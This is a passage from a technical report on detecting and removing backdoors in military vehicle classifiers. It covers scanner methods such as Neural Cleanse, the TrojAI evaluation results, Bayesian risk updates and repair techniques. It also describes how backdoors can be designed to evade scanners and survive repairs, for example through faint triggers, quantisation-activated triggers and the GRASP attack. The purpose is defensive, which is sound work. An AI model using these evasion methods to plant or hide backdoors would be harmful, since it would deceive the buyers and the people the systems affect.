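| Average number of classifiers with a backdoor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one has a backdoor | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Chance that five or more have one | About 1 in 40 million | 1.2% |

Sharing an encoder does not change the average, and it makes the ministry less likely to have any backdoor at all. But it raises the risk of half the fleet failing from almost zero to 1.2%. That increase matters because losing five of ten classifiers on the same night could decide a battle, whereas losing one would be an inconvenience.

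The real difference is probably smaller than in the table, because different publishers may have trained their encoders on some of the same public images. But a widely used encoder is a more valuable target, which could raise its chance of sabotage above 2%.

Sharing components can also weaken cross-checks between systems. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar. A painted trigger should not fool a radar either. But if two camera systems use classifiers built on the same encoder, one trigger could fool both, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either was right.

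### Sorting images for analysts and guiding a weapon

The harm from a false label depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Zhang and colleagues review a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car with a camera, a radar and a laser sensor hit a woman pushing a bicycle. Nobody had attacked the system. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The classification errors became deadly because other software acted on them without allowing for mistakes.

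If the ministry's classifier only sorts images for analysts, a person still decides whether to act, but this guards against some errors better than others. An analyst who is shown a lorry labelled as a tank will probably see the mistake, but if a backdoor makes the classifier label a tank as a lorry, the picture may never reach an analyst. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, people confirm the system's detections but have time to look at only a small share of all the footage, so their review offers little protection against vehicles that a backdoor hides.

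If the classifier guides a weapon, a tank with the trigger may escape attack. A backdoor that labels civilian or friendly vehicles as enemy tanks would be worse, because the weapon could attack them. An enemy would normally struggle to put a trigger on those vehicles, but could choose a marking the vehicles already carry, such as a recognition panel. The chance of delivering the trigger would then be close to 100%. The ministry's own tests give some protection, because the footage probably includes vehicles with its usual markings and would expose the error. The tests would not expose a trigger based on markings the ministry introduces later.

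To compare the two uses, write $r$ for the chance that the classifier has a backdoor and an enemy delivers the trigger, $k$ for the number of times the enemy can use it before somebody notices, $q$ for the chance that each use changes a decision, and $h$ for the average number of deaths when it does. The expected number of deaths is

$$E = r \, k \, q \, h$$

The figures below are again invented.

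| | Sorting images for analysts | Guiding a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor and trigger, $r$ | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Uses before discovery, $k$ | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of changing a decision, $q$ | 25% | 90% |
| Deaths each time, $h$ | 2 | 20 |
| Expected deaths, $E$ | 0.01 | 0.072 |

The weapon is about seven times as dangerous as the analysts' classifier, although both are equally likely to contain a backdoor. It would be 36 times as dangerous if the enemy could use each backdoor only once. The gap is smaller because investigators will examine a strike on the wrong vehicle, while a missed tank leaves no obvious mistake to investigate, so the enemy could use the classifier's backdoor more often. If the enemy could use it 36 times before anyone noticed, the expected deaths would be equal.

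## Scanning a delivered model for a backdoor

A field trial can only test the markings that staff think of. A ministry that holds a classifier's weights can also search the model itself. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, while trigger inversion computes which input pattern would force a given output. Both need white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and structure, so neither can be used on a sealed model under Offer A. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, so no scan can clear every model, but a scan can change the ministry's estimate of the risk.

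### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes some of a model's weights, and the changes may leave a pattern that honest training rarely produces. An analyst usually looks for it in four steps:

1. Collect reference models of a similar design, some clean and some with backdoors planted for the purpose.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread.
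3. Train a simple program on these summaries to tell the clean models from the others.
4. Summarise the suspect model in the same way, and use the program to estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues describe several versions that teams built for the TrojAI programme. One version drops the summaries and uses the weights themselves. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list $T$ and computes

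$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W^\top T + b)}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the reference models. With millions of weights and only a few hundred reference models, this formula could separate the reference models perfectly by chance. Its developers therefore kept only the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

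Comparing weights one by one can also mislead, because reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change a network's outputs. The 500th weight in one model may therefore have nothing to do with the 500th in another. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights mostly keep their neurons in the same order. For models trained from different random starting weights, the developers sorted the weights in each block by size before comparing them.

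A simpler check needs few reference models or none. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each category. If a trigger sends images of every kind to one category, that category has to accept a much wider range of features than the others do, and positive weights tend to accumulate in its row. The analyst adds up each row and compares the largest sum $s_1$ with the next largest $s_2$ and the smallest $s_K$:

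$$Q = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_K}$$

With row sums of 9, 4, 3.5, 3 and 3, $Q$ is 0.83, which would be suspicious. A backdoor that only makes the classifier label tanks as lorries may not produce a high $Q$.

Reference models are especially hard to build under Offer C. The ministry could fine-tune copies of the downloaded encoder and plant harmless backdoors in half of them. But if the encoder already contains a backdoor, every copy starts with it, including the supposedly clean ones. The analysis would then find the ministry's own backdoors and overlook the original one. To avoid this, the ministry needs reference models built on encoders from other publishers, whose weights are harder to compare.

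Weight analysis estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor, but it does not identify a trigger that staff could test. An attacker who knows which statistics the analyst uses can adjust the weights so that those statistics look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, the best-known program for trigger inversion, searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign images from all other categories to a chosen one. It repeats the search for each category and checks whether one category's patch is unusually small. This can indicate a backdoor, because it usually takes a large change to make a clean model classify images of every other vehicle as civilian lorries, while a small patch may be enough in a model with a backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed most of the physical triggers in Wenger and colleagues' face-recognition tests.

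#### The search

A candidate trigger consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern $p$, which sets the colours. Adding it to a clean image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each category $t$, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(F(x'), t) + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \text{TV}(m)$$

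averaged over a set of clean images. CE measures how far the model is from giving the label $t$, $\|m\|_1$ is the total size of the mask, and TV is larger for masks that are ragged or scattered. The program improves the trigger in small steps, much as training improves weights, but leaves the model's weights alone. Jin and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, with up to 300 steps for each category. They stopped early if the model's average confidence in the target label reached 99%.

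#### The outlier test

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how Neural Cleanse turns these results into a verdict. Write $s_k$ for the size of the mask found for category $k$, and $\tilde{s}$ for the median size. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances $|s_k - \tilde{s}|$, and the anomaly index is

$$A = \frac{|\min_k s_k - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

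The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose that a classifier has ten categories with mask sizes of 12, 78, 80, 83, 84, 86, 88, 90, 91 and 95. The median is 85 and the MAD is 5, so

$$A = \frac{|12 - 85|}{1.4826 \times 5} \approx 9.8$$

and the category with the mask of size 12 is the suspected target. If its mask had a size of 72 instead, the index would be about 1.8 and the model would pass. At 65 it would be about 2.7, and the model would fail, although some honest classifiers will have a category that is this easy to imitate.

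Researchers often treat an index above 2 as meaning that the model is at least 95% likely to have a backdoor. That is too generous. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. For a clean classifier with ten categories, the chance that at least one mask is that small is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{10} \approx 21\%$$

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) did find that the threshold of 2 sometimes gives very high false-positive rates.

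#### Where the search fails

The search can also miss a real backdoor. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), it can get stuck on a poor candidate that no small adjustment improves, and so miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. It can also miss faint triggers. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), an attack that adjusts the trigger's opacity produced anomaly indices between 0.09 and 1.76 on six image collections, all below the threshold.

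*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse is unstable and needs careful tuning for each model, dataset and trigger. The paper's attack activates a backdoor only after quantisation, a common way of shrinking a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. When Neural Cleanse ran stably, it gave the full-size models an index below 2 and did not flag them. After quantisation, it flagged the models in four combinations of network and dataset. If the ministry compresses its classifier to fit on a drone, it should scan the compressed version too.

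A backdoor that affects only one category requires a longer search, because a model with ten categories has ten possible targets but 90 possible pairs of true and false labels. A TrojAI team's scanner, K-Arm, saves time by starting on all the labels and then concentrating on those whose masks are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with scanners that complete the search for every label. It still spends some time on slower labels, because in one test model the real target's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of the search.

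Object detectors take even more work to scan, because a trigger might affect any of the many boxes in which the model looks for objects. Reese and colleagues report that scanners designed for image classifiers took an average of 50 hours per object detector, when the contest allowed ten minutes. Another TrojAI scanner, ODSCAN, first picks the most promising pairs of labels, briefly tests all the boxes, and continues only with those that respond most. It also limits the search to polygon-shaped patches. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model and classified 94% of 594 object detectors correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from those for image classifiers.

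Attackers can adapt to these improvements. Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger by following gradual changes in the model's output as a candidate trigger gets closer to the real one. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that reshapes those changes during training, which let the backdoor evade scanners that use trigger inversion and still work.

The table summarises what the ministry needs for each method.

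| | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Required | Required |
| Clean images | None | A set covering the categories |
| Reference models | Usually dozens to hundreds | None for Neural Cleanse; many for some newer scanners |
| Time for each model | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days |
| Result | A probability | A score and a candidate trigger |
| Typical failure | A large model, or one unlike the reference models | A faint or complex trigger, or a search that gets stuck |

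### How TrojAI tested the scanners

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and began the work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. The programme addressed a situation close to the ministry's, in which a buyer receives a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it.

The programme ran in challenge rounds, each with its own kind of model. Testers at NIST (the US standards agency) and other laboratories trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. For each round, they published some labelled models for the teams to practise on and kept the others secret. The teams submitted their scanners as software packages, and NIST ran them on the secret models on a machine with no network connection. A team could submit a new version about twice a day and gradually tune its scanner to the test, so the testers held back a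 further set of models to check for this.

In the early image rounds, the models classified traffic signs in front of street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters that changed the whole picture, and a model could have up to four. Later rounds often came with fewer practice models, in a few cases only one clean and one with a backdoor, which is closer to what a buyer might have.

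TrojAI first ranked the scanners by cross-entropy. If a scanner gives model $i$ a probability $p_i$ of having a backdoor, and $y_i$ is 1 if it has one and 0 if not, then over $N$ models

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.69, and lower scores are better. A single wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, so teams spent much of their time making extreme answers less confident. The programme later switched to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

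The next table shows the best AUC Reese and colleagues list for each method in the image and cybersecurity rounds. The cybersecurity models are mostly small networks that detect malicious files, apps or network traffic. A dash means they list no result.

| Models scanned | Round | Secret test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
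| Image classifiers | August 2020 | 144 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | December 2020 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| PDF malware classifiers | December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware classifiers | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
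| Network traffic classifiers | Early 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The best scanners did well in most rounds, but neither method did best in every round. In the August 2024 round, which tested scanners on classifiers of Windows malware, no scanner met the evaluators' usual standard, and the five best averaged an AUC of only 0.72.

For the December 2020 round, NIST researchers got better results by feeding the outputs of 17 scanners from three teams into one program. Its cross-entropy was 0.148, about 0.08 lower than that of a similar program using only the best single team's scanners. Five well-chosen scanners did almost as well as all 17. The ministry would need many labelled models to train such a combination.

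### What happened when the models changed

The two rounds on object detectors matter most to a ministry that wants to find vehicles. The August 2022 models used two network designs and were trained on a single image collection, while the February 2023 round included more designs and several collections. Between the rounds, the AUC of the scanner that compared individual weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A scanner that used summary statistics scored 0.75. ODSCAN fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, probably because it tests each model's behaviour and depends less on resemblance to other models.

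Weight analysis also depends on how the developer trained the model. In a separate 2022 contest, the models had started from different random weights. Comparing unsorted weights gave an AUC of 0.54 for one group of digit classifiers and 0.44 for traffic-sign classifiers built as vision transformers. Sorting the weights raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.90. But for TrojAI models that testers had fine-tuned from a shared ResNet, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. An analyst who does not know a model's history may therefore make the wrong choice about whether to sort its weights.

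NIST also tested scanners from three of the early image rounds on models from the other two. Most did well only in the round they were built for, although one team's later scanners did better on the older models. The researchers wanted to repeat the test with the September 2022 models, but the older scanners could not load them after an update to PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. If the ministry buys a scanner, it will have to keep the software working and retest it on each new type of model.

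Some features of the ministry's classifier could make it harder to scan than the average test model. NIST compared how often the stronger scanners in each round gave the right answer for different groups of models:

| Round | Group | Correct | Comparison group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 categories | 76% | More categories | 87% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Fewer than 6 categories | 73% | 6 or more | 83% |
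| Object detectors, August 2022 | Trigger causes a wrong label | 67% | All other models | 89% |

A vehicle classifier may well have only a few categories, and a backdoor that makes it label tanks as lorries is a wrong-label attack. In the September 2022 round, scanners were also much worse at finding polygon triggers than photo-filter triggers, and a painted panel resembles a polygon. The groups differed in other ways too, so these comparisons do not prove what caused the errors, but they are a good reason to expect worse results than the headline scores.

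The TrojAI triggers worked almost every time, but fine-tuning under Offer C might leave a weaker backdoor. Researchers tested scanners against weak backdoors only in language models. On question-answering models, most scanners lost less than 0.05 of AUC when the backdoors were weak. On a small group of larger language models, four scanners that had scored a perfect 1.0 on strong backdoors varied widely on weak ones, and the worst was close to guessing. The ministry should therefore include weakened backdoors in its own tests.

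### How researchers evaluate defences

TrojAI's tests were unusually strict. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018 and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a more demanding collection. Most tests used visible patches and false labels. Researchers rarely tested defences against clean-label attacks, and almost never against an attacker who knew about the defence and planned around it.

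The review covers every kind of defence, including cleaning data before training, but nearly 60% of the defences work on finished models. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing five attacks on three image datasets and four network designs. Defences that looked highly effective on small images often did substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks.

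They also criticise papers for leaving out running times and including too little information about how a defence behaves when there is no attack. A buyer needs the false-alarm rate to interpret an alarm, because most of the models it scans will probably be clean. About 80% of the papers provide source code, so the ministry can often measure that rate itself.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

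Natural trojans, the weaknesses that nobody planted, can come from the background of an image. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts aerial images by type of facility. If many schools in the training data have a football pitch and few military bases do, the classifier may treat a pitch as evidence of a school. An adversary who noticed this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

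Trigger inversion can wrongly flag such a weakness as a backdoor, because it searches for any small pattern that changes the label. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern for one CIFAR-10 model that resembled an aeroplane, which naturally made the model output "aeroplane".

#### How often they cause false alarms

The TrojAI evidence is mixed. A Purdue University team found that natural triggers caused many false alarms in the August 2020 round. The team built a filter, Ex-Ray, that compares the features in a candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between the two categories. If a pattern only adds the features that distinguish lorries from tanks, for example, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another scanner by 17–41%.

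Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory then looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models. They had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which uses altered images to make a model resist adversarial examples, but the Purdue team had blamed false alarms on a lack of such training. The laboratory found only a correlation, which did not hold in every round, so the effect of adversarial training on false alarms remains unclear.

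The laboratory also attacked the September 2022 models with computed patches covering 5–15% of a traffic sign, about the size of the planted triggers. It made five attempts on each model. The patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, except where the computation had recovered a planted trigger. Apart from those cases, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign were usually much less effective than computed ones. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

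Trigger inversion rarely recovers a planted trigger exactly. The ODSCAN paper reports that recovered triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, while patches computed for clean object detectors could work more than 50% of the time. A ministry might therefore treat any trigger that works more than 80% of the time as planted, but it could not safely dismiss weaker ones.

#### Measuring a natural weakness

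The ministry can look for some natural weaknesses without a scanner. The laboratory proposed comparing error rates for the same category with and without some irrelevant feature, such as a sandy background. Write $p$ for the error rate on $n$ images with the feature, $p'$ for the rate on $n'$ images without it, and $p^*$ for the rate on all of them together. The test statistic is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

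Suppose the classifier mislabels 40 of 200 tanks on sand and 16 of 200 tanks on grass. Then $p = 0.20$, $p' = 0.08$, $p^* = 0.14$ and $S$ is about 3.5. A difference that large would be very unlikely if sand had no effect. The method assumes that the feature is unrelated to anything else that affects the errors. If all the sandy images came from one blurry camera, for example, the camera might have caused the errors. Staff who test dozens of features should require a higher value of $S$, since some features will look important by chance.

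### Updating the estimate for Offer C

The starting estimate for Offer C was a 1% chance that the finished classifier has a working backdoor. Suppose that a scanner flags 90% of models with a backdoor and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 such classifiers, the results would be:

| | Scanner raises an alarm | Scanner finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
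| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{1{,}080} \approx 8.3\%$$

and after a clean result it is

$$\frac{10}{8{,}920} \approx 0.11\%$$

An alarm therefore makes a backdoor about eight times as likely as it was before the scan, but more than nine out of ten alarms are false. A clean result cuts the risk to about a ninth of its level before the scan.

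These figures assume that the attacker did nothing to avoid the scanner. If the attacker's design reduces detection to 50%, the scanner misses 50 of the 100 backdoors, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 8{,}910} \approx 0.56\%$$

The clean result has then removed less than half of the original risk.

Detecting 90% of backdoors with 10% false alarms is also slightly optimistic for an object detector. AUC gives only a rough guide to these two rates, assuming the scores of clean and backdoored models form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.93, the best result in the February 2023 round, corresponds to about 85% detection with 15% false alarms. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to about 68% detection with 32% false alarms.

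| Scanner | Backdoors flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Same scanner, evasive attacker | 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 0.56% |
| AUC of 0.93 | 85% | 15% | 5.4% | 0.18% |
| AUC of 0.75 | 68% | 32% | 2.1% | 0.47% |

The ministry should measure the two rates on its own kind of classifier. It could train 100 clean vehicle classifiers and 100 with various planted backdoors, and scan them all. If the scanner found 90 of the 100 backdoors, the true detection rate for those types of backdoor would probably lie between 83% and 94%. The experiment would give little evidence of how well the scanner detects types of backdoor that the staff had not thought to plant.

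A second scan helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If another scanner with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its errors were unrelated to the first scanner's, the chance of a backdoor would rise from 8.3% to 45%. However, two trigger-inversion programs would probably flag the same natural trojan, so their agreement would raise the chance much less. Weight analysis may be a better second scan if suitable reference models are available.

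Trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger that staff can test. They can add it to fresh images and see how often it changes the classifier's output, then run the same search on the reference classifier that the ministry trained from random weights. If both classifiers have an equally small trigger for "civilian lorry", the trigger is probably natural rather than planted. If only the supplied classifier has one, staff can build the pattern as a panel and film it from the drone.

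## Reducing the danger in a model that cannot be cleared

A ministry that has scanned a classifier may still not know whether it contains a backdoor. When the example scanner raises an alarm, the chance that the model has a backdoor is about 8%, so if the ministry discarded every suspect model, most of those it threw away would be sound. It can instead repair the weights, filter the images that reach the model, or arrange the rest of the system so that a wrong label does less harm. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem and advise organisations to combine several safeguards.

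### Repairing the weights

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on images the ministry trusts, which may disturb the weights a backdoor uses.

In fine-pruning, a common form of pruning, staff run clean images through the network and delete the neurons that respond least, since neurons that are idle on clean images may respond to the trigger. They then fine-tune the remaining network to recover its accuracy.

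Distillation trains a fresh network, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher, on trusted images. Write $F_T(x_i)$ and $F_S(x_i)$ for the probabilities that the teacher and student give for image $x_i$. Training looks for the student weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(F_T(x_i) \,\|\, F_S(x_i)\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If none of the images contains the trigger, the student has little opportunity to copy the teacher's response to it. The images need no human labels, and the ministry can use this method even on a sealed model, if the contract allows it. Kaneko's proof suggests that a trigger based on a cryptographic secret would not pass to the student through labels alone. A widely tested variant, neural attention distillation (NAD), keeps the old network as the student and corrects it with a fine-tuned teacher.

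SEAM, a more drastic method from the TrojAI programme, trains the model on clean images with random labels until the model loses both its real task and any backdoor. It then restores the real task using a small set of correctly labelled images.

#### Accuracy lost and backdoors left

Papers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses when it is repaired. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also applied each repair to a nearly identical model without a working backdoor. They used CIFAR-10 and the BadNets attack, and repeated the experiment 11 times. In the table, a repair succeeds if the trigger works on no more than 5% of images afterward. The I-BAU repair trains the model to resist computed triggers.

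| Repair | Accuracy lost, backdoored model | Accuracy lost, clean model | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points | 11 of 11 |
| Distillation (NAD) | 2.10 points | 0.33 points | 11 of 11 |
| Fine-pruning | Gained 0.22 points | 1.05 points | 11 of 11 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points | 11 of 11 |

The ministry's model is probably clean, so the clean column matters more. If $p$ is the chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is

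$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

With $p$ at 8.3%, fine-tuning costs about 0.2 points and I-BAU about 5.5.

The perfect success rates do not hold for other attacks. Against four attacks whose triggers spread faintly across the image, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD succeeded in one of 69 attempts. Even against BadNets, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one of eight models that Xu and colleagues trained with a different set-up. The amount of trusted data also matters. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

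Other studies found similar limits:

- *IU* (2026) describes an attack with nearly invisible triggers. Fine-tuning reduced its success rate from about 86% to 82%, and fine-pruning did no better.
- In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), fine-pruning clearly weakened the backdoor only after deleting so many neurons that clean accuracy fell substantially.
- Abad and colleagues tested NAD on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it left an average attack success rate of 33%. On the larger pictures of ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU severely damaged clean accuracy. The researchers used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might do better.

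In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) made a backdoor harder to remove by strengthening a pattern that the network already used to tell two categories apart. In one CIFAR-10 test, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time. They tried three repairs, stopping each before it reduced clean accuracy by more than 5%. The trigger still worked 93% of the time after pruning, 92% after limiting extreme weights and 85% after adding random noise to the weights. It also worked 33% of the time on a clean model, so part of its effect was an ordinary adversarial example, which removing the backdoor would not eliminate.

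Some backdoors are much easier to remove. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) reports that a single step of fine-tuning removed most backdoors that depend on the hardware running the model.

A repaired model may also be easy to infect again. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after a model that answers questions about pictures was pruned, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. If the ministry prunes a suspect classifier, it should therefore check the labels used in later retraining especially carefully.

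#### Using a trigger that the scanner found

Repairs work better when the ministry has a candidate trigger from trigger inversion. Staff add the trigger to trusted images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the model on these images to train it to ignore the pattern. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied this method to versions of the image model CLIP adapted to ten image datasets. For one attack, the average success rate fell from 98.5% to 7.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 81.8% to 81.4%. The same training can weaken a natural trojan, so the ministry does not need to know whether anyone planted the trigger. It does not protect against a second trigger that the scanner missed.

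### Rejecting or cleaning suspicious images

An input filter leaves the classifier unchanged. It either rejects images that seem to carry a trigger or alters every image to disable any trigger it might contain.

Some rejection methods make small changes to known clean images and record how the model's outputs vary. They then reject any new image that produces a very different pattern. The simplest cleaning methods blur each image, because many published triggers contain sharp, fine detail. Blurring is unlikely to help the ministry, because a plain panel has little fine detail to remove and the blur could make a distant tank harder to recognize.

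TrojAI scored such methods by fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains. For a backdoored model,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean model, only the second fraction counts. A method that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.76 on that model.

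In the June 2024 round on street-sign classifiers, a team from the research institute SRI trained a small network to compare the classifier's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images. One version rejected suspicious images, and the other corrected the internal activity so that the classifier would give the right label.

| Method | Attack success left | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
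|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

SRI's network was trained on 288 practice classifiers, half of them with planted backdoors, and on images containing the triggers. The ministry could reuse the 200 practice classifiers it built to test its scanner, but the filter might miss triggers unlike those its staff had planted. The method also worked less well when the reference images showed a different kind of scene. In a separate test of the correcting version, using such images raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

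If the drone's software discards a rejected image, an enemy can still use the trigger to hide a tank. The system should instead send rejected images to an analyst and keep them, because a cluster of rejections around one marking may reveal the trigger.

### Tracing active paths in a network

Høyheim and colleagues developed a repair for classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. They argue that it suits military use because NATO's AI strategy requires reliable models and because armed forces must expect capable enemies who might poison public data or bribe labellers.

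Their method uses the fact that many artificial neurons output zero on any given input. An active path is a chain of weights that links an input to the output through neurons that are not zero. Along these paths the network behaves like a simple weighted sum, so the contribution of feature $j$ to the result for input $i$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its combined weight along the active paths. The repair then takes four steps:

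1. Calculate the contributions for a large set of data, some of which contains the trigger.
2. Group inputs with similar contributions.
3. Find the features that differ most between the groups, and have an expert judge whether the difference is suspicious.
4. Set to zero the first-layer weights that carry those features along the suspicious group's usual paths.

The researchers tested it on about 1.9 million records of network traffic from simulated attacks on a small company. The trigger was an unusual value in one or two fields of a record, and they planted it in 1% of the data. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that the model recognised.

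| Trigger | Before repair, no trigger | Before repair, trigger present | After repair, no trigger | After repair, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One field | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two fields | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The repair needed no retraining and barely reduced accuracy. But the researchers planted both backdoors themselves, in a network with about 10,500 weights, and used a single synthetic dataset. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong natural correlation, so it needs an expert.

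The method is harder to apply to vehicle images. A field in a traffic record always has the same meaning, but a panel can appear anywhere in an image, so deleting the weights from a few pixels would not remove its effect. The method also needs data that contains the trigger. The ministry might have such data under Offer B, if a labeller poisoned the training set, but it would not under Offer C.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

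Two of the researchers who proved that some backdoors are undetectable later showed that a buyer can sometimes remove them without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their approach comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Imagine a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

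$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

This method takes three calculations, each with a 15% chance of error, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user does not need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

A supplier who plants a backdoor chooses one model from the many that would be accurate enough to sell. The researchers guarantee that this choice has almost no effect after cleaning. The buyer gets practically the same predictions as from an honestly trained model, even on inputs that an attacker selects. The method needs only the supplied model's outputs, so it would also work on a sealed model.

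The guarantee has two conditions. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct labels must also follow a suitable mathematical rule, which the buyer generally has to assume. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three kinds of rule.

| The correct labels are close to | What the buyer gets | Main limits |
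|---|---|---|
| A function with only large Fourier coefficients | A complete clean model | Inputs are lists of yes-or-no values, with every list equally likely; needs some trusted labels |
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | One clean prediction at a time | Inputs spread evenly over a convex region; errors can grow about $n$ times |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One clean prediction at a time | As for linear functions, but errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$ |

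For the Fourier case, write each yes-or-no value as 1 or −1. Any function of $n$ such values is a sum

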